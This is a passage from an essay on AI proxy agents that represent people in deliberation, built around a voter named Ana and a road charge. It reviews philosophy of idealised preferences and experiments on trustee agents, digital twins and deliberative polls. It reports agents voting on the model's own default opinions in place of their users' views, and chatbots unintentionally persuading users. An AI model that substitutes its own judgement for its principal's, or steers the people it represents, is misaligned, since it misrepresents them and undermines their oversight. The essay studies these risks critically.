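Correcting a fact is the easiest of these changes to defend, because it serves something Ana already wants. She opposed the charge partly to keep her travel affordable, and she can use the correct price to judge how much the charge threatens that. An agent that imagined her caring less about affordable travel would be replacing her aim, and she may have no present wish that supports the change. A factual correction is also easier to check, because the price is in the proposal, while how much Ana ought to care about asthma isn't recorded in any document.

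The philosopher David Enoch made a related objection to ideal-adviser theories in "Why Idealize?" (2005), which Sobel discusses at length. Putting a fresh battery in a watch makes sense because there is a correct time that the watch might not show. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be nothing to fix. Likewise, if things are good for Ana because she desires them, it is hard to see why anyone should improve her desires first, unless they already have a right answer in mind.

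Sobel replies with an example about ice cream. A careful tester who wants to find out which flavour someone likes best has them cleanse their palate between samples and varies the order. The tester doesn't need to believe that one flavour is correct. The precautions ensure that the person reacts to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste they used beforehand. Sobel argues that giving people information similarly lets them respond to what an option would really be like.

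This is a good defence of only some of the five changes to Ana. It covers telling her the price, and it would also cover letting her experience a week with the charge. It doesn't cover making her more generous, because that changes her without telling her anything new about the charge.

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, suspects that idealisation gets much of its appeal from cases involving simple mistakes of fact. For example, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. If he knew, he would stop caring about it in this way. Harriet, by contrast, wants a colleague to fail and suffer, and wishes she didn't want that. More information won't settle which of her two desires should count. Sobel notes that Michael Smith found no rationale in Humean theories, which base reasons on desires, for favouring a person's desires about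 their own desires. On these theories, the stronger desire has as good a claim.

Fred's plan to kill Steve raises the same problem. Most people will side with the Fred who spares Steve, but probably in large part because they disapprove of murder rather than because of anything about Fred.

True statements can still do harm, even when we distinguish facts from values. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knew this might reasonably regard the book as brainwashing, even though they would find it insightful after reading it. Similarly, an agent could imagine Ana reading forty true stories about children with asthma and none about early-shift cleaners, and call her better informed. Correcting the price is safer because it is a single number and bears on a reason she has already given.

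### Could one adviser weigh every life?

Full information may be too much for one adviser to have. Connie Rosati argued against the idea of a fully informed adviser in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995), which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review.

Rosati argues that the adviser may not care about the same things as the person. Suppose someone freely points out her friends' faults. To understand fully how this makes them feel, her adviser has to empathise with them. But if she lacks that empathy, she may not care what the adviser wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order it because an imaginary self loves it. Railton's theory reduces this problem because it considers what the adviser would want for the person in the person's own position, but those wishes are still the adviser's and may reflect concerns that the person doesn't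 share.

Rosati also argues that the idea of an ideal adviser is incoherent. One person can compare two flavours of ice cream because eating one doesn't change their tastes, but different lives give people different tastes. Rosati's example is a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness". Fully appreciating each life takes a different kind of person, and an adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no personality on which to base a preference.

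The same difficulty could arise for Ana. After ten years without a car, she might love living near her work on a quiet street, but after ten more years of driving, she might find it unbearable to depend on a bus. An adviser that lived both lives would already be changed by the first when it began the second, and one that only read descriptions would not learn what living them was like. Sobel also concluded in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the full-information approach was unworkable. Fifteen years later, he defended idealisation against Enoch.

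Norlin replies that Rosati shows how hard it is to imagine such an adviser but not that one is impossible. The review also notes that her arguments target full information in the strict sense, so a theory about what Ana would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing might avoid them. Rosati also objects that these theories identify people with their current motivations, and so can't properly address what kind of person to become. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that people's ideals are part of their motivations.

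The more modest theory is enough for a proxy agent. To vote on a road charge for Ana, the agent doesn't need to compare every life she could lead, and the facts she lacks might take only a few sentences to explain. Rosati's objection is much stronger against an agent that claims to know what Ana would want after becoming a different sort of person.

### The order in which she learns

Even a modest adviser has to learn things in some order, and Carlsmith thinks the order could matter. People's values often depend on whom they happened to meet or what they read first, and this may be just as true of idealised people.

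If Ana first hears about the boy with asthma, she may see the cost to early-shift workers as a detail that an exemption could fix. If she first hears from a cleaner who would lose a day's wages every month, she may think the cleaner needs protecting and the city should deal with the asthma by buying electric buses. She learns the same facts either way, but her vote could be different.

Supporters of idealisation can hope that such differences disappear after enough reflection, or they can accept that some will remain and rely on what the different versions of the person agree on. Carlsmith grants that relying on agreement can work to some extent. Hardly any version of a person would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so devoting their life to eating bricks would still be a mistake.

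An agent could present the facts to a simulated Ana in twenty different orders, and report a conclusion as Ana's only if the simulation reached it every time. This would be a sensible precaution, but twenty matching answers could reflect the language model's opinion instead of Ana's. In most of Jang and colleagues' experiments, groups of agents ended with nearly the same split of opinion, whatever split they started with.

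### Who chooses the procedure?

Carlsmith mainly criticises what he calls idealising subjectivism, the view that something is valuable to a person if, only if and because that person would value it after some idealising procedure. But a blow to the head can also change what a person values, so defenders of the view have to explain which procedures count as idealising.

The agent could use the same procedure for everybody, such as working out what each person would think if fully informed. But facts can't settle how to choose between things people value for their own sake, and a procedure that adds empathy or calm favours some values over others.

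Another option is to use whatever procedure for reflection the person prefers. But people may be as undecided about how to reflect as they are about anything else, and they can choose badly. Someone might prefer a procedure that never exposed them to anything that could upset their beliefs, which would leave their "ideal" self ignorant.

The theory could instead use the procedure that the person would choose if they were idealised. That is circular, like defining the best voting system as the one that would win a vote under the best voting system. It also rules out very little, since brainwashed people might well approve of their brainwashing. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) similarly argues that Railton's theory either lacks normative force or is circular.

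Carlsmith still finds it useful to imagine idealised selves, but as advisers whom people can follow or ignore. A friend was distressed that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend was free to reject both that self and the procedure that produced it.

If Carlsmith is right, an agent can't learn what Ana really wants just by predicting her better, because she may still have to decide. The agent can tell her that she would probably support the charge if she spent an afternoon with the boy who has asthma. She can go and meet him, or she can reply that policy shouldn't depend on whom she happens to have met, and neither answer is a mistake that the agent could correct.

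### When the improved self is a stranger

If a correct procedure produced an Ana who had read everything and thought about it for a thousand years, she might no longer be Ana in any sense that matters. Yudkowsky asks whether today's Fred, who comes from a hunter-gatherer society, would recognise a future Fred who had learned enough to program an AI. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. This version insists that the mirrors matter enormously but can't explain why to the present Carlsmith.

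One reply is that people change a lot during their lives and are still treated as themselves. Lang (2025) notes in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* that we let people revise their wills, divorce their spouses and withdraw their consent because we accept such changes as genuine. Carlsmith also doubts that the improved self has to be the same person, and suggests psychological continuity might be enough.

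But when someone rewrites her will, she has already changed her mind, whereas Ana's agent would be acting on a change that she hasn't made and may never make. Ana has a say at the meeting because she lives in the city and will have to pay the charge. If she wouldn't recognise the improved version of herself, it is hard to see why that version should have her vote any more than a wise stranger should. This objection doesn't apply to correcting Ana's belief about the price, since she can learn the real price by reading one line of the proposal.

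### Reasoning with the person

Many of these problems arise because the agent reflects on Ana's behalf. It could instead help her reflect. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a language model called iSAGE, to be fine-tuned on material about its user, such as their writing, conversations and past behaviour. It would act as a "moral mirror", describing the values that users' choices seem to express and giving its confidence level and reasons. Even rejecting the description would make users think about whether it fitted.

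The proposal gives the example of Alex, who cares deeply about her family but has a new job with long hours and frequent travel. iSAGE could detect from her calendar and email that she was visiting her parents less often, and suggest a video call before her next trip. It could also show her that, over the past year, success had come to matter more to her and family less. Alex could then decide whether she was happy with the change.

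iSAGE is only a proposal, and Giubilini and colleagues recognise that it could do harm. An environmentalist might give up on the cause after learning how far she fell short of her own standards. A prediction about how someone will change could also help to bring the change about.

Lang considers what such a model should do when its user rejects its description of them. Lang's adviser would model both the user as they are and the person they want to be, and its advice would aim to narrow the gap. Suppose a lapsed vegetarian asks whether to accept a meat dish from a generous host. The adviser mentions the user's vegetarian ideals, and the user replies that they have no such ideals. The adviser may have been wrong from the start, the user may have changed their mind, or the user may still hold the ideals and be making excuses. If the adviser always gives in, it will encourage excuses, but if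 it never does, it will hold people to ideals they have outgrown. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem.

Lang's suggested solution is co-reasoning, in which the adviser and the user owe each other reasons. The adviser might ask whether the user ever held the ideal, what has changed, and whether they have met similar demands before. It would expect a fuller explanation for a large, sudden change than for a small one. If the answers didn't settle the matter, it would leave its models unchanged until it learned more. It would tell users what it thinks they would tell themselves if they were more like the people they wish to be, and would never announce what is right.

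The philosopher Matthieu Queloz objects that a personalised model is meant to predict something the person has to decide for themselves. Lang accepts this objection to models used to tell users what their ideals are, but argues that in co-reasoning the user still makes the decision.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes simpler tools with a similar aim. One is a coach that lets the user do most of the talking and helps them separate what they want from what they think they should want. Another is also called a "guardian angel", but is unrelated to Branwen's design. It would step in when someone was about to do something they might seriously regret, such as sending an angry email. Depending on the risk, it might show a subtle warning sign, ask a question or give an explicit warning. Forethought acknowledges that similar tools could manipulate people, and that those with most to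 gain from reflection may be the least likely to use them.

Before the meeting, Ana's agent could tell her the price, remind her that she once said polluters should pay, and ask how that fits with opposing the charge. She might answer that she never meant it to apply to people who have no bus. The agent would then have a better argument from Ana herself to take to the meeting.

Co-reasoning could still influence the vote unfairly. Lang warns that people can trust machines too much and may accept false claims about themselves. Even true reminders can steer people if every agent gives the same ones. Suppose the agents of 600 opponents all bring up the principle that polluters should pay, and none mentions early shifts. If 120 of the opponents change their minds, the changes will be real, but the agents' choice of what to bring up may have decided the result.

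A proxy also has to accept unexplained changes of mind that an adviser could discount. Lang's adviser may refuse to update its model of a user who can't explain a change of mind. This does little harm, because the user still decides what to eat. But suppose Ana messages her proxy just before the vote to say that she now supports the charge, and gives no reason. The proxy can point out that this doesn't fit what she said last week and ask whether she is sure. If she says yes, it has to vote for the charge.

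## Can an idealised version be told apart from the model's own opinions?

If Ana tells her agent that she now supports the charge, anyone can compare its vote with her message. But if she still opposes the charge, and the agent votes for it because it predicts she would support it with more information and reflection, nobody can check that prediction by asking her what she thinks now.

Ana's agent may have voted for a road charge because it worked out where her own concerns would lead her, or simply because the language model favours road charges. The agent's stated reasons won't show which, because a model that favours road charges can easily find support for them in Ana's file, such as her remark that polluters should pay.

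### One hundred invented voters

In the main experiment on this problem, by Fulay and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, and four models voted on 15 policies on their behalf. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku, all from 2025 or earlier. Ten of the policies were contested, such as raising the minimum wage and increasing immigration. Experts largely agree on the other five, supporting water fluoridation, vaccination for schoolchildren, genetically modified food, low tariffs and limits on carbon emissions. Each policy also appeared in a second wording that reversed its meaning.

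The models first voted on whether each policy would benefit society, without representing anyone. These votes were their defaults. The models then voted as each voter's delegate and as each voter's trustee. As trustees, they estimated benefit on a scale from 0 to 100.

This kind of trustee is only a stand-in for an idealising agent. One of the invented voters, Margaret, is a Republican in poor health who believes in self-reliance. GPT-4o voted against a state pension for everyone over 65 when acting as her delegate, but voted for it as her trustee because she could use the money. Margaret might take the money into account and still prefer self-reliance, so the trustee's vote may not match what she would think on reflection. But a trustee and an idealising agent both replace her stated view with a model's judgement, so the model's own opinions can influence either.

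### One symbol, two meanings

Fulay and colleagues used two formulas for the trustee's vote. The simpler one combines a short-term score and a long-term score:

U = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

The other uses a separate score for each of six five-year periods, u₀ to u₅:

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

In both cases the trustee calculates U for a yes and for a no, and votes yes only if yes has the higher U. But raising α has opposite effects. In the first formula, α is the weight on the short term, so an α of 1 ignores the future. In the second, it is how much a benefit still counts after each five-year delay, so an α of 1 gives the last five years as much weight as the first five.

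Suppose a model scores the road charge for Ana. In the short term a yes is worth 40 and a no 60, since she would have to start paying. In the long term a yes is worth 80 and a no 50, since the traffic would improve. The first formula gives:

| Short-term weight α | Yes | No | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 72 | 52 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 56 | 56 | No (a tie counts as no) |
| 0.8 | 48 | 58 | No |

The vote turns to no once the short-term weight passes 0.6. If the short-term scores go into the first period of the second formula and the long-term scores into the other five, the vote is no when α is 0.2 and turns to yes once α passes about 0.4. Raising α from 0.2 to 0.8 therefore reverses the vote under both formulas, but in opposite directions. Fulay and colleagues average the results of the two formulas at each value of α, which makes sense only if they first reversed one of the scales.

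Ana's vote also depends on how patient the researcher assumes she is. She has told her agent nothing that settles whether α should be 0.5 or 0.7, and the agent would vote differently at those two values.

### Which votes changed

On the contested policies, trustees that gave most weight to the long term voted with the model's default much more often than delegates did.

| | Delegate votes matching the default | Long-term trustee votes matching the default |
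|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican voters, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Support for more immigration, for example, rose from 59% among delegates to 92% among trustees. Because the defaults were mostly liberal, the change mainly affected Republican voters. Poorer voters' agents also changed more than richer voters' agents. A service that switched all its agents from delegates to trustees would leave most Democrats' votes unchanged and reverse a large share of Republicans' votes.

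On policies where experts agree, trustees voted with the experts more often. Agreement rose from 68% to 87% for Republican voters and from 79% to 88% for low-income voters. Fulay and colleagues conclude that trustees can make better-informed decisions where the evidence is clear, but are more biased where it isn't.

### Better judgement or the default again

The first half of that conclusion doesn't follow from the data. Across ten statements and four models, the model's default matched the experts in 39 of 40 cases. A trustee that had weighed the evidence would vote for fluoride, but so would one that ignored the voter and used its default. In the one exception, Claude Sonnet rejected a statement that genetically modified food should be allowed because it is safe. The published results give a single figure for agreement with the default and with the experts, so that case can't distinguish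 the two explanations either.

Some of the detailed results suggest a third explanation, that GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku gave higher scores to whatever the statement proposed, rather than exercising good judgement or expressing a political opinion. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini voted to allow genetically modified food on behalf of every voter, but also voted to ban it on behalf of 97% of them when the statement proposed a ban. Claude Haiku did the same, with 86% for the ban.

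Claude Sonnet's votes on the minimum wage are harder to explain as drift. Its default was against an increase, yet the share of its votes for one rose from 64% as a delegate to 72% as a trustee. The rise may reflect the expected gain to low-paid voters. But the default was also against keeping or lowering the current wage, so a single yes or no may be too crude a measure of the model's opinion.

A better experiment would use issues on which the experts disagree with the model's default opinion. Nobody seems to have run one with idealising agents, and such issues are hard to find, since models learn much of what they know from experts' writing. Researchers could instead create the disagreement by fine-tuning one copy of a model to favour road charges and another to oppose them, then giving both copies Ana's file and asking each what she would think on reflection. If each copy's answer matched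 its fine-tuning, the answers would be the model's opinions and not hers. This test would also work on contested issues, because nobody needs to know the right answer.

Swapping profiles, as in tests of fidelity, would also help tell the two apart. On five of the ten contested policies, including universal healthcare and housing for homeless people, GPT-4o as a trustee voted the same way for all 100 voters, so giving it somebody else's biography would not have changed its vote. Those votes might have benefited all 100 people, but the agent didn't need anyone's biography to decide how to vote.

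### Forecasting a change of mind

The most direct test is to have Ana's agent predict what she will think once she is better informed, and then check the prediction. Ana reads balanced information, discusses the charge with people who disagree, and answers the question again. This can test the modest kind of idealisation that a proxy agent is most likely to attempt, though not what she would think after a thousand years.

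The forecast has to beat something, and the obvious rival is the assumption that she won't change at all:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of assuming no change)

Suppose Ana rates her support for the charge at 40 out of 100 before the discussion and 55 afterwards, and her agent had forecast 60. Assuming no change would be wrong by 15, and the forecast is wrong by 5, so its skill is 1 − 5/15, or 0.67. A perfect forecast scores 1. A score of zero means that the forecast was only as accurate as assuming no change, and a negative score means that idealising her opinion increased the error.

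A good score for Ana alone wouldn't rule out that the agent is forecasting the model's own opinion, the default, for everybody. If the model's own rating of the charge is 60, an agent that forecast 60 for everybody would also score 0.67 on her. If a neighbour moves from 70 to 80, away from the default, forecasting 60 for him is wrong by 20, while assuming no change is wrong by 10. Over the two people, both methods have errors totalling 25, so the default has a skill of 0. An agent that forecast 60 for Ana and 78 for the neighbour would have errors totalling 7 and a skill of 0.72. Adding up the errors before dividing also avoids dividing by zero for a person who doesn't move.

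For a yes-or-no outcome, the Brier score can replace the error. *Change My View?* (2026) uses this method to forecast whether an online post's author will change their mind, and compares the forecasts with how often authors generally do.

### How far people move

Deliberative polls have already collected suitable answers from people. The best-known American example is America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. They discussed 47 proposals in small groups and questioned opposing experts. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, report average support on a scale from 0 to 10, including these results:

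| Proposal | Republicans, before and after | Democrats, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.30 → 2.39 |
| Keep protections for people brought to the US illegally as children | 4.64 → 6.11 | 8.74 → 9.25 |
| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | 3.7 → 4.54 | 8.9 → 9.06 |
| Tax capital gains like wages | 4.61 → 4.58 | 6.35 → 6.49 |

A control group of 844 people, who answered the questions twice without attending, hardly changed their views on these issues. A forecast of no change would have been poor for Republicans on refugees but nearly perfect on capital gains, so a fair test needs many questions.

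Democrats and Republicans were still more than four points apart on the Paris agreement after a weekend of discussion and balanced information. GPT-4o's trustees voted for limits on carbon emissions on behalf of all 100 voters. Those trustees were judging benefits, not forecasting opinions, but idealising agents that were equally unanimous would be wrong about many real people.

Not everyone moved toward a typical model's default. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) found that participants moved left on four of the five subjects but right on the economy. Democrats' support for the most ambitious redistributive proposals changed by up to 40 percentage points. An agent that forecast those shifts correctly would be much more convincing than one that only forecast Republicans softening on immigration, because a liberal default would produce that forecast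 anyway.

One person's movement is harder to interpret than a party's average. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) studied two large online deliberative polls with control groups. It checked whether the more favourable participant in a pair was still the more favourable when both were asked again. In the larger poll, which covered 32 countries, the paper's figures imply that the order held for about 62% of pairs after deliberation. But it held for only about 65% in the control group, where nobody had deliberated, and chance would give 50%. Some of this instability comes from the method, which breaks ties at random, but much of it must come from people answering differently on different days. So part of Ana's move from 40 to 55 may have nothing to do with what she learned, and no agent could have forecast that part.

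Ana's answer may also depend on who sat at her table. In a third event, with 116 groups from American colleges, Goyal and colleagues compared what people said in each group with how the group's opinions changed. Statements that were half a point more supportive, on a scale from 0 to 2, went with a shift of about 0.8 points towards the proposal, on a scale from 0 to 10. Participants who said nothing on the subject also shifted, by about 0.6 points. This is a correlation, and people may have spoken in favour because the briefing had already convinced them. But if the group matters, Ana has no single informed opinion to forecast, and the agent should give a range of answers.

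The accuracy of a forecast also depends on when views are measured. Ten months after the weekend in Dallas, participants' policy views had moved a long way back towards where they started, and the lasting effect seemed to disappear when they were compared with the control group. Fishkin and his co-authors reply that the views to consult are the ones people hold while the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable for a public consultation, but an idealising agent needs to specify when its forecast applies. If Ana had drifted back to 44 by the following summer, the forecast of 60 would be wrong by 16 and the assumption of no change by 4, and the agent's skill would fall from 0.67 to −3.

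### The forecasts so far

Wali and Tayyab (2026) ran this test, or something close to it, at group level in *Before You Poll with LLMs*. They gave five models the demographic details of people who had attended America in One Room. The models answered survey questions as those people, once without the event's briefing materials and once with them. On five questions about the opposing party, such as whether its supporters think clearly, real participants became slightly less hostile. The skill scores below are calculated from the published averages.

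| | Average change in hostility, 0–10 scale | Error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 | – | – |
| Assuming no change | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | 0.23 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 0.71 | −2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 0.83 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 1.15 | −4.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 1.21 | −4.8 |

A baseline that assumed no change did better than all five models, as it did in the Korean reactor poll that Jang and colleagues simulated. DeepSeek came close only because it hardly changed its answers.

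The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in some ways. They were given a briefing and only 13 demographic facts about each person, while the participants also spent a weekend talking to each other. Feelings about the other party are also a special case. GPT-5.1 moved in the wrong direction on 12 of the 47 policy questions, which are closer to a road charge. In another way the comparison favours the models, because the event's results were public long before these models came out. A stricter test would use a poll that hasn't happened yet.

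As a kind of placebo, Wali and Tayyab replaced the political briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as the history of pasta, gardening and chess. GPT-5.1 and Gemini both still became less hostile to the other party, by 0.75 points. That is more than three times the change in real people after a weekend of deliberation, and the articles gave no reason for it. Any agent used to predict what Ana would think after reading about traffic should have to pass the same check. If its version of Ana also becomes more supportive of the charge after reading about chess, the traffic information isn't what changed her mind.

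Tests on individuals have mostly used online arguments instead of organised discussion. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), people read comments from a debating forum and reported how their views changed. Five of the six main models showed no consistent bias, but they still made considerable errors about individuals and couldn't predict which comments people would find convincing. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), every model agreed only slightly with people about whether an argument had changed their view. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) reports that digital twins of 341 participants gave way to other people's opinions more easily than the participants did.

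Nobody seems to have run the full test, in which an agent that knows a person well forecasts that person's opinion after a real deliberation. Some of the data for it may already exist. In an experiment from *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, 1,001 people and their digital twins each gave an opinion, wrote an argument for the other side and gave their opinion again. Researchers could compare each twin's change of opinion with its person's, although writing one argument on one's own is much less than a deliberation.

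### Cheaper checks

Some tests don't need a real person to deliberate. They can expose a bad idealisation, but they can't confirm a good one.

One test is to build Ana's agent on several models and see whether they agree about what she would come to think. Agreement is weak evidence, because the models may share the same opinions. Fulay and colleagues' four models had the same default on 16 of the 20 contested statements. Disagreement is more useful. Given the same kinds of people and the same briefing, Wali and Tayyab's five models produced changes in opposite directions, so they can't all have been right. If one model predicts that Ana would come to support the charge and another predicts that she would come to oppose it, her agent shouldn't vote on either prediction.

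Another test is to present the same facts in different orders, since an idealised Ana whose views depend on the layout of the prompt would be hard to take seriously. However, an agent that always fell back on its default would pass perfectly. Nobody seems to have tried this test on idealising agents, but Wali and Tayyab did move the description of the person ahead of the briefing. This stopped Gemini from moving in the wrong direction on any question, but its changes were still more than five times too large.

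### Agreement after persuasion

The agent could also show Ana its reasoning and ask whether she accepts it, preferably one step at a time: the charge is €5, not €10; traffic would probably fall by a given amount; and her principle about polluters applies to drivers like her. If Ana accepts the first two steps but rejects the third, her answers show where the agent's version of her goes wrong. Asking only about the conclusion would not show this. Step-by-step endorsement also seems to be untested with proxy agents.

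But her agreement would be weak evidence if the agent had talked her into it. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six chatbots, most of them about a policy and the rest about travel. The policy conversations lasted about ten minutes on average. Participants' ratings of American political proposals changed by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and 44% said the chatbot had changed their views, although the researchers hadn't told the chatbots to persuade anyone. So if an agent predicted that Ana would come to support the charge and told her why, the explanation itself could persuade her.

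People may not notice when this happens. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI suggestions, found that writers developed ideas that came from the suggestions. The writers, who could always edit the text, felt in full control. But people often leave AI-written text unchanged, even when asked to correct it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults received AI-written paragraphs stating their political opinions and were told to edit them until they were right. They changed the text only 23% of the time, and mostly in small ways. Some of the paragraphs were probably accurate already, but people approve such text too readily for their approval to be the main test of an idealised opinion.

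Influence isn't always harmful. Hewitt and colleagues found that the average shifts in opinion after policy conversations with chatbots tended to go in the same direction as the shifts in earlier deliberative polls on the same 65 proposals. Conversations about travel had no such effect. Unlike the polls, however, the chatbots didn't bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. The six chatbots also had much the same effect on people, so asking a second chatbot to check the first would add little.

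An AI that asks questions may steer people less than one that gives answers. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people who reflected with an AI before a group discussion reconsidered more at that stage than those who didn't. By the end of the discussion, both groups had moved in the same overall direction, by an average of 0.73 points with guided reflection and 0.79 without it.

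If Ana supports the charge after talking to her agent, the agent should vote for it, but her new opinion doesn't show that the agent's forecast of her views was right. To test the forecast, the agent would have to record it where she couldn't see it, and someone else would have to inform her about the charge. Researchers could also have the agent tell half of a group of opponents that they would support the charge on reflection, and tell the other half that they would still oppose it, using equally good arguments for each. If 60% of each half agreed with what the agent told them, that would be evidence only of how persuasive it was.

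## What part must the person keep?

Nobody can yet show that an agent has correctly worked out what Ana would think on reflection, so the obvious safeguard is to let her decide what it says. If she reads her agent's statement and approves it, her neighbours know that she endorses it. They still don't know whether the agent understood her, because she may have approved the statement in a hurry or after the agent persuaded her. The safeguard also works only if she is asked and has time to answer.

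### From consent to withdrawal

Ana's first decision is whether her agent should join a discussion. Habermolt's agents choose which discussions to join, and Low and colleagues acknowledge that users may not know about most of them. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, 12 people in Britain each helped build an agent to represent their views on household energy. At the start, they all wanted an agent that would give advice and act only with explicit permission. When the researcher later asked about other uses of their agents, such as by academics, companies or government, most preferred to give general consent, hear about each use and be able to opt out.

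General consent would probably suit Ana for routine topics, but it doesn't cover what the agent may reveal. Some participants in the energy study wanted their agents to know about a health condition or a period of homelessness. Knowing this makes sense for an agent choosing how warm to keep someone's home, but the same agent could mention the health condition in a debate about parking. When people consent to a topic, they should therefore also choose which facts the agent may use there.

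Approving every message gives Ana the most protection but takes the most time. If her agent sends three messages in a discussion and she spends a minute on each, one discussion takes her three minutes. At Congress's rate of nearly ninety bills a week, she would need nearly four and a half hours a week, and everyone else would have to wait for her replies. She could instead approve limits, such as letting the agent argue for an earlier bus or an exemption for early shifts, but not support the charge or mention her health. The agent would then need to contact her only when somebody made an offer outside those limits.

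Correcting the agent afterwards takes less time, because Ana has to act only when something is wrong. But the meeting may have voted by then, and if the charge passed by one vote, a correction to the minutes won't reverse it. Habermolt partly avoids this problem because its discussions can stay open indefinitely, and the platform recalculates the result whenever a user edits something.

Ana could also withdraw. Habermolt lets users take back an opinion, but if another agent has already changed its position because of what Ana's agent wrote, that change remains. If she leaves a service altogether, it can delete its notes on her or an adapter trained only on her writing, but removing her words from a model trained on thousands of people is much harder.

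### Eight users out of 91

Few people use these controls. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on Habermolt, only eight had ever revised one. However, 18% of opinions had been revised at least once, so the few people who made revisions may have made many.

It is hard to believe that the number is low because the agents were nearly always right. The platform had 2,404 opinions from 159 agents, or about 15 each. Even if a typical agent had written only ten and got one in ten wrong, about 65% of users would have had something to correct, assuming the errors were independent. Only 9% ever corrected anything. Low and colleagues also found signs that agents were expressing the model's own opinion instead of using the information they had about their users.

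It is more likely that most users didn't look. Little depended on the results, and people might check more carefully if an agent's vote could cost them €25 a week. Habermolt does send a weekly email about one thing the agent has done, with a link for correcting it. A language model uses the agent's own memory of the user to pick the action that seems most likely to misrepresent them. If that memory is wrong about Ana, an opinion that repeats the mistake will look accurate. If it contains nothing about road pricing, the agent's opinion may not contradict anything in it.

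Low and colleagues suggest more frequent reminders and questions that appear while people are already using the site. These would probably help. Over 22 days, with one reminder email, 13 users reviewed 48 of their agents' actions. But more reminders use more of the attention that agents are supposed to save.

### A mistake or a change of mind

Suppose Ana opens her agent's opinion on the charge and changes "opposes" to "supports". If the agent had misread her, the opinion was wrong from the start, and the notes behind it and any similar opinions the agent has written are probably wrong too. If she has changed her mind since talking to the neighbour whose son has asthma, the old opinion was right when the agent wrote it. The service should keep that opinion with its date and use the new one from now on.

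When a user makes an edit, Habermolt has no way to distinguish an agent's mistake from a change of mind. Low and colleagues propose asking users to choose between "my agent got this wrong" and "I have changed my mind". A service that counted every edit as a mistake would penalise agents that had represented people accurately before those people learned something new. If it also trained the agents on those edits, they would gradually learn to predict the opinions people end up with instead of the ones they hold, and the service would be building idealising agents without anyone having decided that it should. If it treated every edit as a change of mind, it would never discover its mistakes.

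In a third case, the agent misstates a person's view and the person then adopts the agent's version. One participant in the energy study supported a cheaper tariff for struggling households that would require them to use power at certain times, partly because it might discourage people from watching television all day. The agent's answer focused on how hard it would be for such households to change their habits, yet the participant said that the agent "has actually very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want". Neither of Habermolt's proposed buttons would record this, so it needs its own button, such as "I hadn't thought of that, and I agree".

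Even a correctly labelled edit doesn't correct what the agent has already said elsewhere. On Habermolt, corrections mostly update the agent's memory, which affects what it writes next but leaves its opinions in other discussions unchanged. The memory is one continuous text, and nobody can trace which lines led to which opinions. Users have to find and correct every old opinion themselves, which takes longer the more active their agent has been. Low and colleagues recommend splitting the memory into separate entries and linking each to the opinions it influenced.

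It would be risky to update all those opinions automatically. Another participant in the energy study opposed a special tariff for poorer households, so the researcher's system added this correction to the agent's description. The correction then led the agent to oppose a different scheme in a later question because it included such a tariff, although the participant was neutral about that scheme. If Ana changes "opposes road charges" to "opposes this charge until there is an earlier bus", the service should show her the other discussions where the old line mattered and let her decide about each.

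### Why silence isn't endorsement

After all this, users will have neither corrected nor approved most of what their agents say. Their silence doesn't show that they accepted it, even though they could have objected. Ana may have said nothing because she agreed, because she never opened the email, or because she noticed a small mistake but didn't have time to correct it.

Organisers could report these groups separately. If 1,000 agents vote for a plan, the public should know whether 900 of their users approved the vote or 900 never saw it. Organisers could also pick 100 users at random and pay them to review one opinion each. If 20 said the agent had misrepresented them, the error rate would be roughly one in five. Organisers can't estimate this rate by counting complaints, because nobody knows how many users checked.

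Explicit approval is better evidence than silence, but the energy study shows how much it can miss. Participants tested their agents on three situations, and the researcher changed the agents' descriptions when the answers were badly wrong. Later, 10 of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. In the same survey, they answered questions about new situations, which their agents answered separately. Some agents took the same side as their person every time, while others almost never did.

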